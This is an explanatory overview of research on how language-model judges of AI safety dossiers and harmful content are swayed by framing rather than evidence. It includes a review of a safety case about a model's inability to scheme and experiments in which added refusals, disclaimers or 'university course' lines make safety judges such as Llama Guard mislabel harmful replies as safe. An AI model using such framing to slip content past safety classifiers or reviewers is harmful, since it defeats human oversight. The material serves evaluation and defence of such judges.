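# Evidence quality and persuasive framing in language models' deployment approvals

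## What is a model asked to judge when it reviews a deployment?

Before a new aircraft, medical device or AI system goes into use, someone usually has to approve it. That person usually works from a file in which the developer explains what the system does, how the team tested it and why the results show it is safe enough. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also review these files. A *deployment-approval scenario* is a test in which a model reads material about a system, called the *safety dossier*, and approves, delays or rejects the system's use. The model's decision or score is its *verdict*.

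Both the evidence in a dossier and its framing can affect a model's verdict. *Evidence* is the content that bears on whether the system is safe, including tests, sample sizes, results, known failures, and gaps. *Framing* is how the dossier presents that content, which can vary while the content stays the same. An approval is useful only if it depends on the evidence, so it matters how much the framing affects the verdict.

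### The model as reviewer

A review needs a prompt, a document and a format for the answer. Researchers call this set-up "LLM-as-a-judge", which *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes as pairing a powerful model with judging instructions and having it evaluate the outputs of other models. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, lists the qualities to weigh, and asks for an explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. It also tells the model to ignore the length of the answers, although the listed qualities include "depth" and "level of detail", which tend to make answers longer.

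Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, applied the set-up to safety documents. Their model receives the text of the document and one criterion to review it by. It returns a rating from 1 (perfect) to 5 (too flawed to support certification). For each problem it also names the part of the document at fault, explains what is wrong and suggests a repair. Two of the four criteria concern whether the argument is well formed and whether a reader can understand it without ambiguity, so a model that rewards clear writing under those headings is doing its job. Only the last criterion asks whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. (Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still needed.)

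A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what decided its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six models pairs of answers with invented labels attached, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. One label gave the answer's supposed date, 1950 or 2025. On factual questions, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the date. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned it in roughly half of their reasons, and their rates still shifted by 37 and 32 points. These models are old by now, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the median language-model judge of 2026 still changed about 10 verdicts in 100, beyond chance, averaged over twelve bias tests. So if a model approves a system and cites the size of the test, that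 doesn't establish that the size mattered. To find out, someone has to change the size and see whether the verdict changes.

### Safety cases and defeaters

In engineering, a *safety case* is an organized, evidence-based argument for considering a system safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, car making and health care adopted them later. AI developers have now begun to write them too.

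Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster of a given size. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. Normally the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) went through a similar process, in which an internal team and the outside evaluation group METR both reviewed a draft that Anthropic then edited. In a deployment-approval scenario, the model both reviews the case and decides on it.

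The argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is the one the decision-maker cares about ("this system is safe enough to use here"). The narrower claims below it would, if all true, make it true, and the evidence is at the bottom. Each link in the tree needs its own justification, because a test result can be accurate and still have little to do with the claim above it.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the tree. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how reviewers handle one. A defeater may start as a vague suspicion that something is missing, which the team then investigates. If the doubt proves right, the developer has to change the argument, and possibly the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small remaining risk. If the doubt proves wrong, it can stay on file for the next person who has the same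 worry. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts about their own cases deliberately, to guard against confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as residual doubt.

A file can skip all this and still look like a safety case. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to write and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry found that the case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers", according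 to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract of *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later spoke of a culture of "paper safety", and in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) he counted bureaucratic length and obscure language among the faults. Yu and colleagues mention that a case of several hundred pages can also push human reviewers into checking its presentation instead of its argument.

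### What reviewing the substance involves

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about *scheming*, which is when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first claim in the case is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a very skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, and the evidence is its poor results on a set of test tasks.

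*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the safety case by six people, which took about four months of working time in total. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked what the top claim covered, whether the logic held, whether sources supported the claims they were cited for, and how much each test result proved. They also made their own list of ways the model could cause harm and developed counter-arguments to the most important parts of the case.

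The first fault they found was that the top claim is much broader than the paper's reasoning. The reasoning is about severe harm through scheming by a model that the company uses internally, but the claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract used the softer wording "almost certainly incapable".

Some of the evidence consisted mainly of a label. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy. They also found counter-examples. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and releasing it had required no stealth.

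The reviewers counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They then asked whether each set of results was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A model might fail the configuration tasks because it uses tools poorly or gives up early, and still know a good deal about its situation. So the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably do these particular things, and weak support to the broad claim that the safety case needed.

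The reviewers nonetheless called the document's argument clearly presented and unusually explicit about its own structure and possible defeaters. A reader who counted eleven tests and took their labels at face value would have been reassured, and would have had to examine the tests themselves to see the problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about another developer document, Anthropic's published account of its tests. It finds the account thorough and honest about its limits, but some of the verdicts more confident than the methods warrant.

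Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's own assessment, so that neither the developer nor a colleague influences their judgment. The team's records give this some support. Their notes from the first solo reading already contained many of the doubts they later developed, along with a few significant ones that the structured review never covered, such as the assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot. But this is one team's experience, and no second team read in the other order for comparison. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, and some of the faults they list are departures from a format that Bloomfield helped to devise. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a deployment or had meant it as research.

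### A constructed example: the triage dossier

In a smaller, invented example, a hospital wants to use an AI system that reads the notes taken when patients arrive and sorts them by urgency. The system must miss fewer than 0.1% of emergencies. In the test described in the dossier, it missed one of 6,000 past emergencies. If future cases resemble those, the true miss rate is below about 0.08% with 95% confidence, so the system meets the requirement.

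Now suppose the team had tested only 400 emergencies and the system had missed none. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.75%, more than seven times what the hospital allows. A system that missed 0.5% of emergencies would get through 400 emergencies without a miss about 13% of the time. The team could truthfully write "no missed emergencies" only in this second dossier, even though its evidence is weaker.

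*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater, and the triage dossier could face any of them. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false, such as the system missing two heart attacks in a week on a pilot ward. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for instance because the team left out patients whose diagnosis was unclear. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but disputes the step from it to the conclusion. For example, if all 6,000 test patients were adults and the hospital also treats children, the result is accurate but the conclusion doesn't follow.

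A *surface cue* is one feature of the framing. Five surface cues matter here, and the test result is the same in every row of the table.

| Surface cue | Plain dossier | Dossier with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident tone | "We conclude that the system meets the limit." | "The system meets the limit, beyond any doubt." |
| Length | The result appears once, in a sentence. | The result fills three pages, with no new fact. |
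| Formatting | Running text | Headings, bullet points and a table |
| Named authority | The first line gives the result. | The first line quotes a famous physician: "Good triage saves lives." |
| Reassuring vocabulary | "the triage system" | "the trusted, safety-first triage system" |

### Why real dossiers cannot settle the question

In real dossiers, good evidence and good prose tend to appear together, because a team that tests carefully often writes carefully as well. This makes it hard to tell from a model's reviews of real dossiers which of the two its approvals follow.

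In a hypothetical set of 100 dossiers, half have strong evidence and half have weak evidence. Of the strong dossiers, 40 are well written, compared with 10 of the weak ones. A reviewer who looks only at the evidence and approves the 50 strong dossiers has approved 80% of the well-written dossiers and 20% of the others, and so appears to be swayed by style. A second reviewer, who looks only at the prose and approves the 50 well-written dossiers, has approved 80% of the strong dossiers and 20% of the weak ones, and so appears to have decent judgement.

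The link between prose and quality can also change while a reviewer is relying on it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the complexity of the writing in scientific preprints (longer sentences, longer words) with whether the papers later passed peer review. Among papers written without AI help, more complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication. The association reversed among papers that showed signs of AI assistance, and the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. A judge that favored complex prose would have tended to agree with peer review on the first group and disagree with it on the second. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified causes, and publication is a flawed measure of quality here because the reviewers who decide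 it may have been influenced by the prose.

Correcting for this statistically is difficult. In the invented example, the 20 dossiers whose evidence and prose differ in quality would be enough to identify the second reviewer, but somebody would first have to establish which dossiers have strong evidence without being swayed by the writing. The DeepMind review needed four months of work to do this for a single case. Such dossiers are also likely to be unusual in other ways that could affect the verdict. A strong but badly written dossier may come from a small team or from people working in a second language, or it may concern an unfamiliar kind of system.

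An experimenter can avoid the problem by writing the dossiers instead of collecting them, and varying evidence quality and persuasive framing independently. For the triage system, this gives four dossiers, each reporting either 6,000 or 400 test cases in either plain or persuasive language.

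## When does a change of wording change the evidence?

These four dossiers are useful only if the persuasive versions add no information about the system, and it is easy to add some by accident. For example, the sentence "outside experts confirmed this result" makes a dossier more persuasive, but it also adds evidence, so a reviewer who approves that version more often may be correctly responding to the added evidence.

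*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separately measures the effects of two kinds of added text. A *tone-only* addition is commentary that makes no new claim. A *claim-adding* addition contains a new statement that could be false. In a safety dossier, that statement must also bear on whether the system is safe.

| Sentence added to the triage dossier | Kind | What could be false |
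| --- | --- | --- |
| "We are delighted to share these results." | Tone-only | Nothing about the system |
| "Few things matter more than patient safety." | Tone-only | Nothing about the system |
| "We thought carefully about how the system could miss an emergency." | Claim-adding | The team may never have done this |
| "Hospitals across the country already use the system." | Claim-adding | No other hospital may use it |
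| "A nurse rereads every note that the system marks as non-urgent." | Claim-adding | The nurses may skip this |

The third sentence shows that the sorting depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Zhou and colleagues studied AI judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply contains harmful content. In one of their tone-only texts, the chatbot says it has "thought carefully about the potential for harm". The reply contains the same instructions whether or not that is true. In a safety dossier, an almost identical sentence is a claim that the team looked for hazards, and whether the team did so is part of the evidence.

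### The five cues

The confident version of the triage dossier states that the system meets the limit "beyond any doubt". A result of one miss in 6,000 cases cannot support that much certainty. The overstatement gives a reviewer no reason to change its verdict on whether the hospital should use the system, but a reviewer judging whether the argument supports its conclusion should mark the confident version down.

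Hedges are harder to classify. Suppose the team writes "one confirmed miss" instead of "one miss". The extra word may be a careful writer's habit, or it may mean that doctors could not settle the diagnosis of a second patient. If the system missed that patient too, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from about 0.08% to about 0.105%, which exceeds the 0.1% the hospital allows. If "confirmed" does signal a possible second miss, an experimenter who deletes it to make the dossier sound surer also removes evidence that the system may fail the hospital's requirement.

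The strength of a dossier's evidence depends on how many of its results could have come out differently, whatever its length. Repeating one result over three pages changes only the presentation. Adding the sentence "The 6,000 patients came from hospitals whose records we had not used to build the system" also makes the dossier longer, but it removes an obvious doubt.

**Formatting.** If the team puts its results in a table with a row for each age group, a reader may notice that the row for children is empty. A paragraph could describe the adults and never mention children, and a reader may miss the gap even if the paragraph contains the same facts as the table. Sarah Fisher, of University College London, argues that people who react differently to two equivalent descriptions need not be irrational, because they may not recognize that the descriptions are equivalent. A model that finds the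 gap only in the table has failed to read the paragraph properly, which is a different fault from being impressed by tables. An experimenter who looks only at the verdicts can't tell the two faults apart.

The reassuring phrase "robust safeguards" is only praise if the dossier describes the safeguards elsewhere. If it doesn't, the phrase is a claim that safeguards exist, with no way to check it, and the reviewer should ask what the safeguards are. "A nurse rereads every note" is much better, because someone could visit the ward and find that it is untrue.

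**Named authority.** A famous physician's remark that good triage saves lives is not evidence about the system under review. An independent auditor's signature can be evidence if the auditor examined the data and would have refused to sign if the data were bad. A prestigious job title doesn't establish either condition, though it may still indicate that the person knows the subject, and how much weight to give that can be partly calculated.

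### How much should an endorsement count?

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave eleven open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each model answered every question nine times, once with the question alone and eight times with a final line in which a person of a certain rank endorsed an answer without giving reasons. For each of the four ranks, the person endorsed the correct answer in one version and a wrong answer in another.

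The clearest results come from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions correctly when given only the questions. The table shows the change in its accuracy in percentage points.

| Who endorsed an answer | Correct answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
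| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

With a physician's help the model was right about 92% of the time, and with a physician's mistaken help about 19%. It also became more confident on average when the physician was wrong. Oddly, it did worse when a first-year student endorsed the correct answer. (Mammen and colleagues describe that effect as near zero in their text, but their full results give a loss of 12.7 points.)

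Other models were less regular. On the same questions, a first-year student's wrong endorsements raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 18 points, while correct ones raised it by only 6. Adding any line at all seems to have changed how this model answered, and Mammen and colleagues did not test a neutral line. Comparisons between endorsers' ranks are therefore safer than comparisons with the unaided score, and they do show an effect. A physician's endorsement raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 39 points when correct and lowered it by 6 when wrong.

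The models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The team measured the probability of each answer letter without letting the models write out their reasoning. This made the experiment repeatable but a poor test of the paper's claim that reasoning models are just as easy to mislead.

A model can be right to give a physician's endorsement more weight than a student's. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, and an endorser picks the right one with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. By Bayes' rule, the endorsement multiplies the odds of the endorsed answer, against any other answer, by (*k* − 1) × *r* / (1 − *r*). For example, suppose a model assigns answer A three times the probability of answer B, and somebody endorses B on a question with four options. If that person is right 90% of the time, the factor is 27, and the model should now assign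 B nine times the probability of A. If the person is guessing, the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose the model has no information about the endorser's reliability and treats every value of *r* as equally likely. The average is one half, so the factor is 3, and A and B come out equal. In the experiment, each rank was also right half the time. The physician was therefore no more reliable than the student, but the models saw each prompt separately and could not have learned this. Whether a loss of 36 points is too much deference depends on how often real physicians are right about questions that are hard for the model. Mammen and colleagues did not measure this, so their results show that models weigh rank heavily but not that they weigh it wrongly.

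Endorsements count for less in a deployment decision. The question of whether the system is safe enough has only two answers, and with two answers the factor for an endorser of unknown reliability is 1, so the endorsement should change nothing. The developer also chooses whose opinion to print. If it can find some physician to praise the system whether or not the system is safe, the praise gives no information about safety, however much the physician knows about medicine. An auditor's signature avoids this problem only if auditors sometimes refuse to sign and the reviewer would hear about a refusal.

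Mammen and colleagues also looked for a connection between rank and writing style in models' internal activity. They recorded this activity while a model processed answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's style, with no titles attached, and calculated the average difference. When they subtracted this difference, models were less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement. A dossier written in an expert's style might therefore get some of the benefit of an expert's signature without having one. But the two sets of answers also differed in content. In a published example, the expert's answer contains more biology. It explains that the gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from the immune system of bacteria and makes precise cuts in DNA, while the beginner's answer compares CRISPR to find-and-replace in a word processor.

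### When the model could check for itself

In the exam questions, a model could weigh the endorsement only against its own knowledge. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied a case where the model could examine the evidence directly. They showed models short pieces of C and C++ code, along with notes from a static analyzer (a program that examines code without running it), and asked whether each piece contained a security flaw. Every piece of code had a flawed version and a repaired one.

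Some of the notes were false. A *false assurance* was a note on flawed code claiming that a missing safety check was present and citing a line where the model could look for it. In one case, that line only returned an error value. A *false alarm* was a note on repaired code claiming that a check was missing when it was there. For comparison, the models also reviewed the same code with true notes about the same operations.

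Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It correctly cleared 79% of the repaired code when the notes contained false alarms, up from 67% with true notes. Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance and repeated the experiment on seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model set-ups.

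The models' answers suggest why. The models tended to respond to an alarm by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it, but they often repeated an assurance as fact without verifying it. A word search of deepseek-chat's answers found that it disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This suggests that it could usually check the assurances but often didn't unless asked. Difficulty may still explain part of the difference, because it is harder to establish that something is absent than to find something that is present. Among 57 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm in 48 cases and every false assurance in only 36.

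Some trust in the notes was reasonable, since Liu and Gao's prompt described the analysis as exact for the code shown. But the same description accompanied the false alarms, which the models readily disputed, so it cannot explain why they disputed false assurances less often. Printing the cited line of code next to the false claim did not help. On new code, giving deepseek-chat a list of the claims that the separate check had refuted raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, gained half as much, which could be chance.

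When a model can check a claim, the reliability of an unknown source hardly matters. This is relevant to deployment reviews because a safety dossier consists mostly of assurances. If the summary of the triage dossier promises "no missed emergencies" and a table in the appendix lists one, a model may well accept the summary, although Liu and Gao tested short functions, and a dossier runs to several hundred pages. Nothing in the file can confirm or refute the assurance that a nurse rereads every note. Liu and Gao did not test false assurances of this kind, because they designed all of theirs so that the model could refute them.

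### Is style itself evidence?

One objection to this approach is that a reviewer who ignores the writing loses information, because careful teams tend to write clearly and admit what they don't know. On this view, even a change in tone alone may justify a different verdict.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, make a version of this argument for logically equivalent descriptions. A treatment that 85% of patients survive is the same as one that 15% die from, but a doctor is more likely to mention survival if the treatment compares well with the alternatives. In an earlier experiment, Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record to a manager, and people were more likely to give the number of successes when the team was strong. Listeners can therefore learn something from the choice of wording. An experimenter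 who assigns the wording at random removes this information, but the listener doesn't know that. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that reacting to wording in a laboratory does not prove bad judgment outside it.

Logical equivalence isn't enough to make two wordings the same evidence, and "caught 5,999 of 6,000 emergencies" may well suggest something different from "missed one of 6,000". But a developer applying for approval, unlike a doctor advising a patient, has a reason to choose the favorable wording whatever it thinks of the system. The more reviewers reward that wording, the weaker it becomes as evidence about the system.

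A dossier's style justifies a weak initial expectation about its evidence, but very little once the reviewer can see that evidence. In the invented set of 100 dossiers, 40 of the 50 well-written ones had strong evidence, so a reviewer who knows only that a dossier is well written should put the chance of strong evidence at 80%. After reading that the team tested 400 patients, the reviewer knows the evidence is weak, however good the prose. Style then adds nothing to the estimate of safety, so P(safe | evidence, style) = P(safe | evidence), provided that style is related to safety only through the evidence in the file. This condition fails when the writing also reflects something outside the file, such as a failed test that the team left out.

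*The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a study's wording adds to other facts about it when predicting whether the study will replicate. It used 299 attempts to repeat published studies in psychology and behavioral economics, of which 42% succeeded. One program was trained on facts such as the number of participants, the size of the effect and who the authors were. Given one study that replicated and one that did not, it identified the one that replicated 69.6% of the time. A program trained only on the wording did so 70.3% of the time. Training on both raised the figure to just 72.5%, and the resulting program beat the one trained on the facts alone in only about 70% of random splits of the data.

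That is roughly what the reply predicts. Wording is informative on its own but adds little once the facts are known. Even this small gain may overstate the value of style, because a study's wording also contains details of its method that were not among the recorded facts. Studies that held up had more detailed and confident prose, while studies that failed were vaguer and more positive. Confident tone would therefore have been a useful cue for reviewers, but upbeat vocabulary would have misled them.

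Most of these papers predate language models, which have made good writing easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) finds that workers' written job proposals used to signal their ability, and that language models disrupted this. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an online labor platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. In science, Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers with signs of AI assistance, more promotional language went with a lower chance of publication, the same reversal they reported for complex prose. They worry that editors will now rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would replace one surface cue with another.

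Making a dossier more candid is more likely to change the evidence than polishing it, largely because most candor is content rather than style. A list of known failures is a set of claims about the system, so a reviewer who gives a team credit for including one is responding to content. Vagueness is also largely a matter of content. If the triage team never explains how it chose its 6,000 patients, the dossier is missing evidence, and the reviewer can object to that without judging the prose.

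The remaining part of the objection affects only close decisions. Suppose a reviewer approves a system when it is at least 95% confident that the system is safe, and suppose that good writing still multiplies the odds of safety by 1.2 after the reviewer has accounted for the evidence. The writing can then change the verdict only if the evidence alone would make the reviewer between about 94% and 95% confident. The weaker triage dossier, with its 400 test cases, is far outside that range. A model that rejects the plain version of that dossier and approves the persuasive one has given style far more weight than these findings can justify.

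## How can the framing be changed while the evidence stays fixed?

To test whether good writing can win approval for a weak dossier, an experimenter needs a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of a document that should differ in only one respect, in this case framing. If a model then approves one version and rejects the other, the cause is either the framing or chance.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses a simplified model to show why agreement between several judges cannot replace pairs of documents that differ only in style. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of a part due to the document's quality and a part due to its style. If quality and style vary independently and follow the same bell curve, an analyst can swap the labels "quality" and "style" and the model will fit the scores just as well, however many there are. But if the judges also score a second version of each document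 that differs only in style, subtracting one set of scores from the other removes the part due to quality.

The hard part is making a second version of the document with different framing but the same evidence. An experimenter can add a fixed piece of text and leave the rest alone, have a model rewrite the whole document under strict rules, or have a model rewrite it twice and compare the two rewrites.

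### Adding fixed text

The simplest edit to the triage dossier is to add one warm sentence at the top, such as "We are delighted to share these results." The experimenter shows the model each version separately and compares the verdicts. A program can confirm that the rest of the text is byte-for-byte identical.

Zhou and colleagues, who drew the distinction between tone-only and claim-adding text, added framing text to 600 chatbot replies, 300 containing harmful material and 300 refusals. They wrote six additions to make a harmful reply sound responsible and three to make a refusal sound dangerous, which produced 2,700 altered replies. A program checked that each still contained the original reply unchanged. Eight automatic judges then labeled every version safe or unsafe. One judge was a list of keywords, and the others were language models, with GPT-4o-mini used twice under different grading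 prompts.

For each judge and addition, the team calculated a *flip rate*, the share of cases whose verdict changed after the edit. They counted only replies that the judge had labeled correctly beforehand, so every flip is a new mistake. They also measured each judge's *noise floor*, how often it changes its verdict when shown the same input again. A flip rate below the noise floor is little evidence that the edit had an effect.

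The two additions that misled a language model most often both add a claim. One is a short refusal before the harmful material, and the other is a statement that the material is for a university course.

| Judge | Noise floor (%) | Flip rate, short refusal (%) | Flip rate, university course (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, first prompt | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second prompt | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
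| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Adding the same few words to the same replies misled GPT-4o-mini about one time in five and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never. Llama Guard 4, which developers use to filter harmful content, was vulnerable in a different way. DeepSeek-Chat was so inconsistent on identical input that its flip rates can't be used to measure the effect of the additions.

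The short refusal also made GPT-4o-mini less consistent. When it read the same reply three times, its verdicts differed 10% of the time for altered replies, compared with 0.5% for the originals. A noise floor measured on the originals can therefore be too low for the altered replies. But noise explains little of the result here, because taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

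The tone-only additions are a better guide to the effect of framing than the text that added claims. Together they flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, both several times the noise floor, and at most 0.6% of any other language model's. Claim-adding text flipped about three times as many verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, so pooling the two kinds would have exaggerated the effect of tone.

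A flip rate can also miss an effect. When the team added a disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful replies it had previously missed, and no verdict changed in the other direction. Its flip rate for the disclaimer was still zero because the rate excludes replies the judge initially got wrong. A deployment reviewer that becomes stricter when it reads reassurance is also sensitive to framing, and a flip rate could miss that sensitivity.

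Changing only the grading prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the short refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. The second prompt tells the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, but the first already told it to judge content over tone and warned it about replies that refuse and then comply. The second prompt is also shorter and places more emphasis on whether the harmful content is specific and usable. Zhou and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

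One of the researchers read 145 of the replies, a second person reread 40 of them, and neither found any whose original content had changed. But added text can change what a reply means even when the original words stay the same. If an experimenter writes "The figures below are illustrative" above the triage dossier, the test report is unchanged but no longer counts as evidence. The short refusal has a milder form of this problem. It also presents the harmful material as hypothetical, so the team cannot say whether the refusal or the hypothetical framing misled the judge. They also did not vary the length or position of the additions. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all.

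The result also depends on whether the judge sees the two versions together. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put an apology in front of chatbot replies and asked eleven older models whether the original or the altered reply was safer, where the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R favored the original by 49. When the models instead compared two different replies, adding the apology to one of them moved GPT-4 Turbo's preference by only 15 points, and Command R's by 8 in the opposite direction. If two replies are otherwise identical, a judge can only use the added words to choose between them. A deployment reviewer normally sees one dossier, so the experimenter should show the versions separately.

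Adding fixed text to a dossier cannot test every surface cue. A preface can praise the triage system, but making each sentence of the dossier sound more confident requires editing the body.

### Rewriting the whole document

In *Style Over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-Based Peer Review*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. Claude made each paper more confident in one version and less confident in another. In two other versions, it imitated the habits of native and non-native writers of English, without adding grammatical mistakes. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

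The rewriting prompts required Claude to keep every fact, claim, number and citation, add nothing new, copy technical terms word for word and stay close to the original length. For the confident version, Claude had to use fewer *hedges* (such as "may" and "suggests") and more *boosters* (such as "clearly" and "demonstrates") without changing the strength or scope of the paper's claims. Claude saw only one section at a time, so it could not bring in material from elsewhere in the paper.

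The team then ran *manipulation checks*, which test whether an edit changed what it was supposed to change and nothing else.

| Measure | Original | More confident | Less confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosters per 1,000 words | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 1.5 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Similarity to the original (maximum 1) | | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Factual consistency with the original (maximum 1) | | 0.965 | 0.895 |
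| Factual consistency after deleting hedges and boosters | | 0.965 | 0.935 |

The writing became more or less confident as intended, but by very different amounts. If an original paper of 8,000 words had 12 hedges, the less confident version would have about 109 and the more confident version about six. The comparison is therefore mostly between heavily hedged papers and fairly normal ones.

All six reviewers rated the confident versions higher on average, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. With a pass mark of 4.5, it accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference, rating the confident version higher for 36% of the papers and the hedged version higher for 27%.

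Native and non-native versions received almost the same ratings, and no reviewer had a statistically significant preference. To test whether the edit was too slight to notice, the team told the reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style on 126 of the papers. GPT-5.5 then rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and three other reviewers also showed a clear preference. So at least these four could detect the difference, but it had little effect on their original ratings.

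### Did the hedged papers make the same claims?

The hedged papers, which reviewers marked down, also have lower factual-consistency scores. These scores come from AlignScore, a program that estimates whether one text supports the claims in another. If the hedged versions lost or weakened some claims, the reviewers may have been responding partly to a change in the evidence.

Deleting hedges and boosters closes 0.04 of the 0.07 gap between the two versions. The rest could be measurement error. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six such metrics, including AlignScore, and found that many respond inconsistently to edits that don't change the facts.

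The high similarity scores do not show that the evidence stayed fixed. They come from an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* and found that they generally struggle with numerical details, such as whether a market share grew by 2% or by 20%. In the rewritten papers, the similarity was still 0.998 after a ninefold increase in hedges, so a missing caveat would hardly change the score.

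Macharla Vasu and colleagues also ran their rewriter on passages from their own paper, and the rewrites changed some of the claims. One passage says that "the rewrite should preserve the scientific content of the original paper". In the confident version, the rewrite "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a result. Another passage describes changing a paper's style "while preserving" its content. In the hedged version this became "while seeking to preserve", so the reader can no longer tell whether the attempt succeeded. The confident edit could do real damage in a safety dossier, where changing "a nurse should reread every note" to "a nurse rereads every note" would turn a hospital rule into a claim about what happens on the ward.

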